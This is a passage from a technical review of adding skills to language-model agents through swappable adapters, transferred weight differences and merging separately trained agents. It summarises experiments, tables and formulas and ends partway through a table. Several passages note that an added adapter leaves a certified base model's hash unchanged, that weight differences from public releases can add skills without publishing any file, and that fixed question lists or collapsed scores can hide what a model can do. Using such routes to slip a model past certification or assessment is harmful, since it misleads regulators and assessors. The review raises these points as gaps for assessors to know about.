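The Fauxthon adapter's contribution is harder to judge. The base model passed 22 tasks in JSON and Fauxthon without an adapter, and with only 50 tasks per combination, a rise from 22 to 30 could partly be luck. The 22 passes are odd, because the base model failed all 500 program tests when Ge asked it for Fauxthon in a single answer. The agent had up to 20 turns to correct its work, so the harness may have provided some of the skill that Ge meant the adapter to add.

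### Tasks that needed both adapters

Self-switching passed only 4 of the 50 tasks that needed both adapters. Ge estimated how many passes to expect by multiplying the pass rates on the two combinations that needed one adapter each. For self-switching, this gives 37/50 × 30/50, or about 22 tasks out of 50, far more than the 4 it passed. For the file-type rule, it gives 18/50 × 30/50, or about 11 tasks, and the rule passed 8.

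The model may have been repeating a habit that helped on other tasks. On tasks in Fauxjson and Python, it found that it could also write the Python with the Fauxjson adapter, which the fixed rule never did, and it passed twice as many tasks as the rule. If it did the same when the program had to be in Fauxthon, the program would fail. Ge did not test this explanation, but suggests training the model to choose its adapters better.

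Four passes out of 50 is also weak evidence that self-switching can combine two new skills at all. The 95% confidence interval for 4 out of 50 is about 3% to 19%, which overlaps with the interval of 0% to 7% for 0 out of 50. Ge ran each task once, with one training seed, one base model and a library of two adapters. The experiment shows clearly that a working agent can gain a new skill from a separate file. It doesn't establish how well an agent can switch between several such files, or whether adapters could turn a model that isn't already an agent into one.

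### How one adapter destroyed the agent

Ge mixed the two sets of training examples and trained a new rank-16 adapter on all 40,000 of them, rather than merging adapters by averaging their weights. This new adapter failed every task.

Outside the agent loop, when Ge asked for a single answer, the third adapter was the best of the three. It got 44 of 50 Fauxjson translations right, against 23 for the Fauxjson adapter, and passed 360 of 500 Fauxthon program tests, against 290 for the Fauxthon adapter. Inside the loop, it failed the control tasks in JSON and Python, 42 of which the base model passed. From the transcripts, Ge concluded that the adapter had forgotten ordinary JSON and Python, and that its Fauxthon programs followed the notation's rules but did the wrong thing.

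Forgetting a notation may not be the whole explanation. With the Fauxjson adapter loaded throughout, the model passed no tasks in Fauxjson and Python. When it could switch adapters, it used that same adapter for both kinds of file but passed 37. The main difference was that the base model could handle the rest of the task. This suggests that the adapter also damaged skills needed throughout a task, such as choosing the next step or reading a result, though Ge did not measure them separately.

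The adapters also reduced the model's general skill. On HumanEval+, a standard set of Python exercises, the model scored 3.7% with the adapter trained on both notations and 7.3% with the Fauxthon adapter. With self-switching, it stayed close to the base model's score. HumanEval+ is about the harshest possible test for an adapter trained to write scrambled Python, so these scores are weak evidence about adapters trained on ordinary material. They do show a risk in testing adapters with short questions, because an assessor who did so would have ranked Ge's worst agent first.

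### What narrow training costs in other models

Adapters trained on less artificial material also cause forgetting, but the amount varies widely. In *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026), small models learned a catalogue of tools through adapters so that they would not need to read it each time. On 100 general multiple-choice questions, a Gemma model fell from 84% to 69% with a rank-8 adapter and to 67% with a rank-32 adapter. A Qwen3 model fell from 75% to 46%. Qwen3 may have lost more partly because its adapter was larger relative to the base model, with 1.62% as many parameters, compared with 0.63% for Gemma at the same rank.

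An adapter described in *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) did much less harm. It taught Qwen3-8B to write FORM, a specialised language for algebra, and the model lost at most 2.6 points on three general tests. The adapter had 0.5% as many parameters as the model, but size cannot fully explain how much harm an adapter does, since Ge's adapters all had the same rank and did very different amounts of harm.

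Further training can also bring a lost skill back. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (2026) examines Goedel-Prover-V2, a model trained on 1.8 million examples of formal mathematics and then with reinforcement learning on problems in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. On a standard function-calling test, the model it was built from scored 89.4%, while Goedel-Prover-V2 scored almost nothing. Training Goedel-Prover-V2 on just 100 recordings of an agent working in Lean substantially improved its general tool use. A hundred examples from one field are unlikely to have taught tool use from scratch, so much of the skill had probably survived the earlier training. An assessor therefore cannot conclude from a poor score on agent tests that a model is far from being an agent.

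### Switching on research tasks

*WeAct* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of switching on ordinary tasks. It trained three adapters for Qwen3-32B, one each for planning, searching the web and writing up the answer. The model has one tool to load an adapter and another to release it. Ge's training data consisted of translations and coding exercises, but *WeAct* used nearly 7,000 recorded research sessions, so each adapter learned to continue a task already under way, call tools and return control when its stage was finished.

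One study used eight sets of research questions to compare letting the model choose its adapters with having the harness load them in a fixed order.

| Method | Average accuracy on eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Base model with tools | 33.1% |
| One adapter trained on everything | 38.7% |
| Full fine-tuning | 42.8% |
| Three adapters, model decides | 43.2% |
| Three adapters, fixed order | 45.5% |

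Each average has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so self-switching's lead over full fine-tuning is well within noise, and even the fixed order's 2.7-point lead is modest. Both switching methods clearly beat the single adapter, which had as many parameters as the three together, and they beat every merge of the three adapters into one.

The training material also seems to affect forgetting. Full fine-tuning lowered the model's score on IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, by 15 points, while the single adapter lowered it by about 3. Using one adapter for several skills did not ruin the agent's performance here as it did in Ge's experiment, probably because the adapter's training examples were agent work.

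Shi and colleagues then added a fourth adapter, for calculating with code, by registering its name and a short description. The gains were small, such as a rise from 26.5% to 29.0% on 200 science questions, and performance on general agent tasks did not drop. Their test required the hashes of the base model and the three earlier adapters to stay the same. A file's hash is a fingerprint that changes if any part of the file does. A regulator who relied on the base model's hash to recognise a certified model would therefore not notice the new skill.

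Ge acknowledges that making narrow skills easy to train could also make it easier to attach unwanted ones to an open model, but argues that full fine-tuning could already add them. But full fine-tuning would change the base model's hash.

### One small file per skill

Agents often receive a new skill as a document that explains a procedure, which the harness adds to the model's prompt at every step. In *Skill-to-LoRA*, Zhang and Qi (2026) turned each of 21 such documents into an adapter of about 24 MB for Qwen3.6-27B. They had a model generate example tasks and answers from each document, then trained the adapter to give similar answers without the document.

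With the matching adapter loaded, the agent passed 65 of 210 software tasks, compared with 59 with no help and 54 with the full text. The six-task difference could easily be chance. On all six skills that Zhang and Qi compared, however, a single adapter trained on pooled examples did worse than the separate adapters. On tasks that involved setting up GitLab, a service for managing code, the pooled adapter passed 3 of 10 and the separate adapter passed 7.

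The pooled adapter's failure was milder than the one Ge saw, but it supports the same conclusion. An agent's skills may therefore arrive as dozens of small files from different people, and an inspector who looks at only one will miss most of what the agent can do.

### Adapters that do not take over

In the experiments by Ge and by Shi and colleagues, the loaded adapter takes over the conversation. *Adaptive Minds* (Shekar and Krishnan, 2026) describes a system in which the base model keeps control, sending an adapter a question, reading the answer and deciding what to do next, as it would with a search engine or a calculator.

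This limits the harm a badly matched adapter can do. Shekar and Krishnan tested the system on graduate-level science questions for which they had no suitable adapter. When the system passed each question straight to an adapter, accuracy fell from the base model's 33.8% to 13.1%, mostly because the adapters wrote long explanations instead of the short final answer the test required. When the base model consulted the adapters and wrote the final answer itself, it scored 32.5% on a subset of 80 questions.

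A base model in charge must also recognise when an adapter would help. Shekar and Krishnan's router picked a suitable adapter from a library of 30 for 98.3% of 60 handwritten queries, but those queries contained obvious clues, such as the word "regex" in a question for the regex adapter. The router chose the function-calling adapter for only one of 100 requests that called for it but didn't mention functions or tools. An assessor with a fixed list of questions could therefore easily miss a skill that the system uses only when a request is worded in the right way.

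Some of the gains from adapters are also smaller than they look. One adapter raised accuracy at sorting legal clauses from 0% to 84%, but the base model had failed because it used its own labels instead of the numbers the test required. Shekar and Krishnan say the adapter learned a format more than law.

The phone assistant that Vijayvargiya and Lokesh built doesn't have to choose between its two adapters because each has a fixed job. The executor adapter talks to the user and calls tools. After each exchange, the harness switches to a state-tracking adapter, which adds a few lines to running notes on the user's goal, exact values, finished steps and unresolved errors. The executor then works from the notes instead of the full conversation. In the tests where Qwen3.5-122B played the user, the two adapters scored 0.69 on tasks with several tools, compared with 0.51 for a single adapter that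 read the whole history. On ToolAlpaca, a set of tools and tasks from another source, the two adapters scored 0.67 and the single adapter 0.69. Writing the notes takes the phone about 1.3 seconds after each turn.

Shekar and Krishnan also built software that makes new adapters on demand. In their example, it collected text from 66 web addresses, generated 302 questions and answers from it, and trained an adapter on electrical drawings, all in about 21 minutes on one graphics processor. They propose letting an agent start this process whenever it lacks a skill, but have not yet shown that adapters made this way are as good as those that people prepare.

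## Moving a tool-use skill between models as a weight difference

Teaching a model to use tools by reinforcement learning requires it to attempt each task many times. Tang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Knowledge is Not Enough*, looked for a way to do this training only once. They trained a model to use film-related tools, then subtracted its original weights from its trained weights. Adding the difference to models that had been trained on the manuals of other tools, but had never practised with them, raised average success with those tools from 21.9% to 32.2%.

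All these models began as copies of one base model. Other researchers have added weight differences to newer releases, older releases and models of a different design. Some of the resulting models outperformed models trained directly, and others lost most of their existing skill.

### Parametric Skill Transfer step by step

Tang and colleagues' method, Parametric Skill Transfer, separates facts about a subject from the skill of using them. Supervised fine-tuning on documents supplies the facts, and reinforcement learning supplies the skill. The model practises in a source subject and later has to perform in a target subject.

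1. Supervised fine-tuning of the base model on source documents gives the weights $\theta_S^{\text{sft}}$.
2. Reinforcement learning on source tasks, starting from those weights, gives $\theta_S^{\text{rl}}$.
3. Subtraction gives the weight difference, which they call a skill vector: $v = \theta_S^{\text{rl}} - \theta_S^{\text{sft}}$.
4. Supervised fine-tuning of a fresh copy of the base model on target documents gives $\theta_T^{\text{sft}}$.
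5. Addition gives the final model: $\theta_{\text{final}} = \theta_T^{\text{sft}} + \lambda v$.

The scale λ was 1 in every experiment, although Tang and colleagues suspect that the best value varies with the model and the subject.

For example, a weight might start at 1.00. Training on the source documents moves it to 1.10, and reinforcement learning then moves it to 1.07, so its entry in v is 1.07 − 1.10 = −0.03. In the fresh copy, training on the target documents moves the same weight to 0.95, and adding v gives 0.92. Subtracting the base model's 1.00 in step 3 instead of 1.10 would have given +0.07, which combines the effects of reinforcement learning and training on the source documents.

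The skill vector may still contain some information from the documents the model practised on. To reduce this, Tang and colleagues split the source material into batches and repeated the first three steps on each batch. In each new round, they added the previous round's skill vector before reinforcement learning, so the model had to refine the same skill on unfamiliar facts.

### Practice on films, tests on everything else

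The tools came from ToolBench, a collection of more than 16,000 APIs (interfaces through which one program calls another) in 50 categories. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on only the 111 APIs in the Movies category. Tang and colleagues then tested the skill vector in 20 other categories, such as finance, weather and email.

The experiments used a closed-book setting, in which the harness lists the names of the APIs but not their descriptions or parameters. Full documentation for thousands of APIs would make every prompt long and expensive, so the model has to remember how each API works. In each category, the model trained on the API definitions, plain-language descriptions of them, and questions and answers about them. It also trained on the opening steps of recorded attempts, which taught it the format of a tool call.

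During reinforcement learning, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini simulated the services being called. It checked each call against the API's documentation and generated a realistic response or an error message. The model being trained gained 0.1 for a valid call, lost 0.1 for a failed call, and lost 0.2 for a badly formatted call or an invented tool name. It gained 0.2 for ending the task itself and lost 0.5 for reaching the limit of five turns. GPT-4.1, a stronger OpenAI model, scored the whole attempt, giving 1 point for a solved task or 0.5 for a partly solved one.

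The skill vector raised success in all 20 categories, averaged over three runs. In one recorded task, a user asked for download links to two Instagram items, and the tool returned a message that the account was private. The model without the skill vector then called a series of tools that did not exist. The model with the vector, which had learned the same manuals, tried the second item, got the same message, and told the user that the account was private.

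The reward penalized broken formatting, calls to nonexistent tools and failure to finish, and these mistakes look much the same whether the tool concerns films or the weather. That is probably why practice in one category helped in the others.

The average is based on only 189 test queries across 20 categories, from 44 for video and images down to three each for advertising and text messaging. Tang and colleagues highlight the rise from 0% to 11.1% in text messaging, but with three queries and three runs, this is one success in nine attempts. The improvement in every category is stronger evidence than any single figure. About two thirds of the tasks still failed, and a simulated service does not reproduce the outages and undocumented changes of a real one.

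The target model also needed its own supervised training before the skill vector was added. This training is unavoidable in a closed-book test, because a model that has never seen an API's parameters cannot guess them all. An ordinary harness puts the documentation in the prompt, which might make the training unnecessary, but Tang and colleagues did not test the skill vector that way.

### Compared with practice on the target itself

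A second set of experiments compared the skill vector with reinforcement learning on the target model. The model had to learn the contents of documents averaging more than 21,000 tokens, then answer questions without seeing the documents again. On ten test documents, supervised training alone scored 32.9%, and adding the skill vector raised the score to 44.6%.

Reinforcement learning on the target documents reached 38.2% after 25 steps, 44.0% after 75 and 46.2% after 100. The 100 steps took 91 minutes per document on eight A100 graphics processors, while adding the vector required no further training. Scores were still rising at 100 steps, so more training might have widened the 1.6-point gap.

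The order of the steps made a large difference. When Tang and colleagues added the skill vector before the supervised training on target documents, the model scored 36.5%. When they instead continued training the source model on those documents, it scored 30.3%, lower than a model that had never practised. Later training evidently weakens a skill already in the weights.

Splitting the practice into rounds mattered less. With ten source documents and the same total amount of reinforcement learning, one round gave 42.9%, five rounds of two documents gave 45.3%, and ten rounds of one document gave 42.1%.

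The advantage also shrank when the model had more to remember. On short passages from SQuAD, a question-answering test, the skill vector added 17.2 points when the model learned one passage at a time, 8.1 points with 200 passages and 5.8 points with 2,067. With 200 passages, supervised training on study material that GPT-4.1 wrote scored 59.4%, slightly above the skill vector's 58.7%.

### What near-zero similarity proves

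Tang and colleagues explain these results by geometry. They measured the angle between the change A that supervised fine-tuning makes to a weight matrix and the change B that reinforcement learning makes:

$$\cos(A,B)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}B_{ij}}{\lVert A\rVert\,\lVert B\rVert}$$

The cosine is 1 when the two changes point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. It averaged −0.0018 for the long documents, −0.0019 for SQuAD and −0.0020 for ToolBench. Tang and colleagues conclude that knowledge and skill occupy separate parts of the weights and can be combined without interfering.

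Almost any two unrelated changes to a large matrix are close to perpendicular. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, two random changes typically have a cosine of about 0.0002 in magnitude. So, as a control, Tang and colleagues compared updates from the same kind of training. Two supervised updates from different documents had a cosine of 0.031, and two reinforcement learning updates had a cosine of 0.026. Both values are small, but they are more than ten times larger than the cosines between supervised and reinforcement learning updates, so matrix size alone does not explain the near-zero result.

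Their mathematical argument is less secure. It shows that if the inputs x to a layer are spread evenly in all directions, the expected overlap between the signals xA and xB is proportional to the sum in the formula above, and so close to zero. But an average of zero can hide a great deal of interference. Take

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

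The products of the matching entries of A and B sum to 1 − 1 = 0, so the matrices are perpendicular. For the input (1, 0), both matrices give (1, 0), so the signals reinforce each other. For the input (0, 1), A gives (0, 1) and B gives (0, −1), so the signals cancel. If most of a layer's inputs resembled (0, 1), the skill would erase the knowledge. Tang and colleagues justify assuming evenly spread inputs by pointing to the normalisation that language models apply between layers, but normalisation fixes the scale of each input and does not spread the inputs' directions evenly.

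The paper's figures also show that a low cosine does not mean two weight changes do different jobs. The source and target reinforcement learning updates were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.026. Yet adding the source update to the target gained 11.7 points, compared with 13.3 points from 100 steps of practice on the target itself. The experiments support the claim that addition works in these cases, but nobody has yet varied the cosine to test whether it is the reason.

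### Between releases of one model family

Companies often update a base model without changing its architecture, so the weights of the old and new versions still match entry by entry. *Chat Vector* (2023) made early use of this match by subtracting the weights of LLaMA-2 from those of LLaMA-2-chat, which Meta had trained to follow instructions. Adding the difference to a LLaMA-2 model with further pre-training in another language gives a model that can chat in that language. *ParamΔ for Direct Weight Mixing* (2025) proposes that such arithmetic can replace a model's whole post-training, the stage in which developers teach a pre-trained model to follow instructions and reason, and reports comparable performance.

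In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025), Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues subtracted the weights of Llama 3.0 8B from those of its instruction-following version and added the difference to Llama 3.1 8B. They also made the reverse transfer, from Llama 3.1 to Llama 3.0. The table gives accuracy in per cent on tests of exact instruction-following (IFEval), mathematics (GSM8K and MATH) and general knowledge (MMLU).

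| Model | IFEval | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base model | 36.4 | 56.6 | 19.3 | 66.8 |
| with the difference from 3.0 | 83.3 | 79.8 | 29.9 | 65.1 |
| Meta's own Llama 3.1 Instruct | 80.5 | 86.5 | 50.3 | 72.9 |
| Llama 3.0 base model | 34.5 | 55.6 | 17.3 | 66.7 |
| with the difference from 3.1 | 76.6 | 82.8 | 44.7 | 70.0 |
| Meta's own Llama 3.0 Instruct | 76.6 | 81.1 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

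In competition mathematics, the score depended on which release supplied the weight difference. Llama 3.1 with the difference from Llama 3.0 scored about the same as Llama 3.0 Instruct, while Llama 3.0 with the difference from Llama 3.1 scored 16 points above its own Instruct version. If this also holds for agentic skill, someone could add to an old certified base model a skill that its developer worked out only for a later release. Nobody would have to publish a file, because anyone can compute the difference from two public models.

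The same arithmetic can also transfer language training to a newer model. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.0 Instruct on Turkish, Malagasy and Sinhala and added each resulting weight difference to Llama 3.1 Instruct. On general-knowledge questions, scores rose from 27.7% to 43.2% in Turkish and from 27.6% to 32.3% in Malagasy. The Sinhala score fell from 33.0% to 32.3% because the newer model was already better at Sinhala than the fine-tuned older one.

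Two studies of reasoning also report gains, but their tests are weaker. In *Reasoning Vectors*, Zbeeb, Hammoud and Ghanem (2025) took two public versions of Qwen2.5, both trained on GSM8K problems, one with supervised fine-tuning and the other with GRPO. They added the difference between the two models' weights to Qwen2.5-Instruct. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this raised GSM8K accuracy from 55.3% to 58.9% and lowered accuracy on science questions from 39.6% to 38.1%.

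Zbeeb and colleagues' headline gains are larger because they also told the enhanced model to think step by step, but they report no result for the original model with that instruction. The Qwen models' starting scores are also low. Lin and colleagues measured 81.1% on GSM8K for Llama 3.0 8B Instruct, a model of similar size, which suggests that the test setup lowered the Qwen models' scores. Subtracting the weight difference cut the smaller model's GSM8K score from 45.1% to 33.4%. Zbeeb and colleagues take this as a sign that the difference holds reasoning ability, but they did not check whether a random change of the same size would have lowered the score as much.

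Oguchi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Japanese Large Language Models with Reasoning Vectors*, subtracted the weights of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from those of s1-32B, a version trained to reason, and added the difference to a Japanese model with the same architecture. Correct answers rose from 4 to 10 on 30 competition problems translated into Japanese, and from 7 to 16 on the English originals. The researchers ran the test once and counted a response as correct if the right number appeared anywhere in it, a grading method they call a temporary solution. This method probably favours the enhanced model, because a model that reasons at length writes down many numbers.

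### When adding a difference makes a model worse

To find out when transfer works, Lin and colleagues used five saved stages of OLMo 2 7B, a model whose developers published snapshots from its pre-training. M1, M2 and M3 come from the main stage of training on web text. M4 and M5 come from a shorter second stage with higher-quality data that included mathematics and science. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned each snapshot on the same 220,000 mathematics examples, computed the five differences, and added each one to the other four snapshots. These are the GSM8K scores in per cent:

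| | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 | M5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot alone | 13.2 | 19.4 | 24.4 | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| with the difference from M1 | – | 26.6 | 32.0 | 27.5 | 19.6 |
| with the difference from M2 | 19.0 | – | 39.8 | 25.9 | 17.3 |
| with the difference from M3 | 14.3 | 25.0 | – | 68.6 | 70.3 |
| with the difference from M4 | 11.8 | 18.0 | 22.6 | – | 77.1 |
| with the difference from M5 | 11.9 | 16.0 | 24.0 | 72.9 | – |
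| Fine-tuned directly | 45.1 | 50.7 | 60.4 | 75.7 | 75.5 |

The weight difference from M4 raised M5's score to 77.1%, above the score from fine-tuning M5 directly. The difference from M2 lowered M5's score from 65.5% to 17.3%. All five snapshots come from one training run and have the same architecture and vocabulary, so a difference can match a model's matrix dimensions and still sharply lower its score.

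Lin and colleagues conclude that transfer works best between models whose weights are close together, and that stronger models make better use of a transferred difference. Closeness cannot be the whole explanation, because the distance between M3 and M4 is the same in both directions, yet the difference from M3 improved M4 while the difference from M4 slightly harmed M3.

Another possible reason is that a weight difference stores only what fine-tuning added to the model it came from. Fine-tuning raised M3's score by 36 points and M4's by only 11, since M4 had already learned much of the mathematics in pre-training. M4's difference would therefore contain little that M3 lacked. Similarly, for tool use, a difference taken from a base model that could already work as an agent might add little to a model that could not.

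Adding a weight difference can damage a model and still leave it a better starting point for fine-tuning. After further fine-tuning, the damaged M5 models reached 78.6% and 78.7%, about three points above M5 fine-tuned without any transfer. An assessor therefore can't conclude that a base model is safe from a skill just because its score collapses when the difference is added.

### Robot action models

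Robotics offers a test closer to acting in the world. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements for a robot. Song, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Cap Vector*, wanted to give such models better spatial perception without repeating an expensive form of training for each new task. They fine-tuned a pre-trained model twice on the same small set of simulated tasks, once in the ordinary way and once with an extra objective that teaches spatial perception. The difference between the two results is the capability vector:

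$$\gamma=\theta_{\text{extra objective}}-\theta_{\text{ordinary}},\qquad \theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{pre-trained}}+\alpha\gamma$$

The scale α plays the same role as λ in Parametric Skill Transfer. The new model still needs ordinary fine-tuning on each target task, which can erode the added skill, as Tang and colleagues found with documents. Song and colleagues therefore penalise changes to the weights that the capability vector altered. On a set of long tasks, the model succeeded 94.8% of the time with the penalty, 91.2% without it, and 86.2% with ordinary fine-tuning and no capability vector.

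In the harder test, Song and colleagues moved the vector between simulators. They extracted it from ten tasks in LIBERO, where one arm handles household objects, and used it for ten two-armed tasks in RoboTwin. Average success rose from 6.7% to 31.8%, close to the 33.1% that the compute-intensive training achieved. More than half of the gain came from two tasks: handing over a microphone, which went from 4% to 99%, and stacking bowls, which went from 8% to 59%. Two other tasks did not improve.

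The choice of source tasks mattered as much as the method. A vector from ten longer LIBERO tasks gave 23.7%, while one from a set of 90 tasks gave only 9.4%. Song and colleagues suspect that when every task has its own objects and background, the model learns to recognise the scene instead of judging positions. In a separate test, varying the backgrounds within each task produced better vectors.

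The vector from simulation also helped physical robots. Song and colleagues tested it on industrial tasks with a UR3 arm. After fine-tuning on 100 demonstrations per task, the model with the vector beat ordinary fine-tuning on every task. They also sent the vector to two outside groups with different robots. In one group's task, moving four test tubes in sequence, success rose from 36% to 53%. These results show that a skill can transfer from simulation to the laboratory and between robot bodies, but each vector was always added to the same pre-trained model it came from.

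### Another generation or another family

Zbeeb and colleagues require the two models to share an architecture and vocabulary, and preferably a pre-trained ancestor. They leave transfer from a Llama to a Qwen model as an open question. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026), a study of adapters on phones, is the most careful test of what happens when these conditions fail. The researchers trained adapters to predict which of 15 tags each of 19 users would give a film, then replaced the base model under them. Accuracy is in per cent.

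| Change of base model | Old model and adapter | Old adapter moved to the new model | New adapter trained on the old model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B to its updated release | 58.9 | 51.6 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B | 54.3 | does not load | 56.2 |
| Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B | 58.9 | does not load | 59.5 |
| Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini | 57.0 | 8.9 | 56.7 |

The updated release of Qwen3-4B has the same architecture and vocabulary as the original, so the old adapter loads without errors. But its score fell 7.2 points, it did worse for 18 of 19 users, and it got 23% of its previously correct answers wrong. This is a failure for the users, though much of the skill survived. For comparison, a new adapter trained on general film tagging, with no personal data, scored only 44.5%.

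The weight difference does not fit the Qwen3.5 models at all. They have fewer layers, use a different mechanism in three quarters of them, and recognise about 248,000 tokens instead of 152,000. Phi-4-mini has the same number of layers and the same width as Phi-3.5-mini, and a few of the matrices still fit. Copying only those matrices changed 107 of 2,555 predictions and raised accuracy by 0.3 points.

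Chen and colleagues then tried LoRASuite, a method for mapping an adapter's weights onto a new model. The mapped adapter scored 8.9% in the table, close to guessing among 15 tags and far below the 26.3% that Phi-4-mini scored with no adapter. Fine-tuning it on 100 labelled examples raised its score only to 26.2%. The released code did not support this pair of models, so Chen and colleagues rebuilt the method from its equations, and an error in their version could explain part of the failure.

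*Cross-LoRA* (2025) claims to move adapters between different language models without data or training, by aligning the main directions in each model's weights. Two methods for image generators rely on similarity between the models. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models* (2025) maps adapters from Stable Diffusion XL to a smaller model distilled from it, whose layers remain strongly correlated with the original's. *LoRA-X* (2025) proposes making adapters portable from the start by allowing them only to strengthen or weaken features the base model already has. That restriction might suit an artistic style better than a new tool-use skill. None of these methods has been shown to carry an agent's skill between language models.

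Chen and colleagues succeeded by training a new adapter on the new base model to reproduce the answers that the old model and its adapter gave to a set of inputs, without reusing the old weights. Matching the old model's probabilities for all 15 tags worked better than copying only its top choice. When the phone had kept none of the user's inputs, the new model wrote film descriptions for the old one to tag, and accuracy ended 1.3 to 2.2 points below the original across the three changes of model generation. With stored inputs, the whole move to Qwen3.5-4B took 38 minutes and used a fifth of the battery on one phone.

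Choosing a film tag takes one short answer, but an agent has to make a long series of decisions. The equivalent for an agent would be to record the old model at work and train a new adapter on the recordings, much as Zhou and colleagues trained their AppWorld adapters on recordings of successful attempts. This requires a working agent to copy and some computing time, but the two models don't need to have any matrix shapes in common. The new base model can therefore still learn the skill even if a change of architecture stops the existing adapter from loading.

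## Merging separately trained agents into one model

Tang and colleagues moved one skill from one model into another, but developers can also merge several finished agents with different skills into a single set of weights. Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* with a coding model, a tool-calling model and a model for very long texts. The merged model did about as well as each specialist at its own task, and merging took 75 seconds. Researchers who merged agents built for longer tasks had mixed results, and some of their merged models lost skills that one of the original agents had.

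Developers merge agents partly because reinforcement learning on many tasks at once is hard to organise. Every task's environment and reward program must run in parallel throughout training. Yuan and colleagues write that the developers of UI-TARS-2, ByteDance's agent for operating graphical interfaces, avoided this by training specialists in separate environments and then merging them with a simple interpolation of their weights.

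### Task arithmetic, TIES and DARE

Most merging methods start from the weight differences τ₁, τ₂ and so on between each model and the shared base model θ₀. Task arithmetic adds them up with a scale λ:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tau_i$$

With λ = 1/N, the merged model is the plain average of the N models. With λ = 1, every change is applied at full strength, but changes that several models made to the same weight add together. People usually choose λ by trying several values on test data.

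TIES is designed to stop the models' changes from cancelling each other. It keeps only the largest changes in each model, typically the top 10% to 30%, and sets the rest to zero. For each weight, it then adds up the remaining changes and averages only those with the same sign as the total. Suppose three models changed a weight by +0.030, +0.010 and −0.016, and TIES kept all three changes in the first step. It then discards the negative one and averages the others to +0.020, whereas the plain average is +0.008.

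DARE randomly drops a fraction p of each model's weight changes and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p), which keeps the expected size of each change the same. With p = 0.9, one change in ten remains, at ten times its original size. If two models changed the same weight, both changes remain only 1% of the time, so overlaps become rare. A separate method, either task arithmetic or TIES, then combines the remaining changes.

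### How averaging dilutes a change

Researchers developed these methods on models trained with supervised fine-tuning, which tends to change most of a model's weights a little. Yuan and colleagues found a different pattern in three public agents that other groups had trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning. CURE writes programs and tests for them, ToolRL chooses and calls tools, and MemAgent answers questions about very long texts. They counted a weight as changed if it had moved by more than 0.00001.

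| Agent | Weights it changed | Share of those that no other agent changed | Changed by this agent alone, as a share of all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (CURE) | 3.2% | 6.3% | 0.2% |
| Tool use (ToolRL) | 46.2% | 40.8% | 18.8% |
| Memory (MemAgent) | 54.3% | 47.5% | 25.8% |

If three agents start with a weight of 0.500 and only the tool agent changes it, to 0.530, their plain average is 0.510. Averaging has removed two thirds of the tool agent's change. The other two agents gain nothing from this, because they had no competing change to that weight. Yuan and colleagues call this effect signal dilution. With ten agents, it would remove nine tenths of the change.

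One experiment checked whether these changes matter by adding to the base model only those unique to one agent. The model improved markedly at that agent's tasks and got hardly any worse at the others. Shrinking the same changes to a third of their size, as averaging over three models does, sharply lowered the scores on that agent's tasks.

TIES and DARE reduce dilution but don't eliminate it. TIES trims every model at the same rate. If it keeps the largest 20% of changes in a coding agent where training meaningfully changed only 3.2% of the weights, most of what it keeps is noise, which is then averaged with other agents' real changes to the same weights. DARE randomly drops changes and enlarges the rest only enough to compensate, and the averaging that follows still divides them by the number of models.

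### Reinforced Agent Merging

Yuan and colleagues' method, Reinforced Agent Merging (RAM), handles each weight according to how many agents changed it. If no agent changed it, the weight keeps its original value. If one agent did, RAM uses that agent's change in full, so the weight in the example becomes 0.530. If two or more did, RAM averages only those agents' changes. For example, if the tool agent changed a weight by +0.030, the memory agent by −0.010 and the coding agent not at all, RAM applies +0.010, whereas a three-way average would give +0.007.

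Averaging still weakens the shared changes, so a second version, RAM+, enlarges the unshared ones to compensate. The size of the enlargement follows from a short calculation. Suppose that an agent's gain on its own task is the sum of a part C_shared, from weights that other agents also changed, and a part C_unique, from weights that it alone changed. If merging shrinks the shared part by a fraction r, the agent keeps its full gain when

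$$(1-r)\,C_{\text{shared}}+\lambda\, C_{\text{unique}} = C_{\text{shared}}+C_{\text{unique}}\quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = 1 + r\,\frac{C_{\text{shared}}}{C_{\text{unique}}}$$

Nobody can read these two gains off the weights. Yuan and colleagues therefore assume that every changed weight contributes equally on average, and replace the ratio of gains with ρ, the number of shared changes divided by the number of unshared ones. They set r to 0.1 and cap ρ at 2 to keep the factor from growing too large:

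$$\lambda = 1 + 0.1\cdot\min(\rho,\,2)$$

The published shares are enough to work out each agent's factor. For the coding agent, ρ is 93.7/6.3, or about 14.9. The cap cuts this to 2, which gives a factor of 1.20. For the tool agent, ρ is 59.2/40.8, or 1.45, which gives a factor of 1.15. For the memory agent, ρ is 52.5/47.5, or 1.11, and the factor is also 1.11. The tool agent's change of +0.030 therefore enters the merged model as about +0.034.

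The cap has a large effect here, because without it the coding agent's factor would be about 2.5. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of equal contributions is also rough. The choice of r matters less, since the average score stayed between 64.8 and 66.6 as they varied r from 0 to 0.2. They report the value that did best on the same tests, so the published score for RAM+ may be slightly too high.

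### What the merged model could do

The main comparison uses twelve tests, four each for coding, tool use and memory. Each domain column below is the plain average of that domain's four tests.

| Model | Coding | Tool use | Memory | All 12 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
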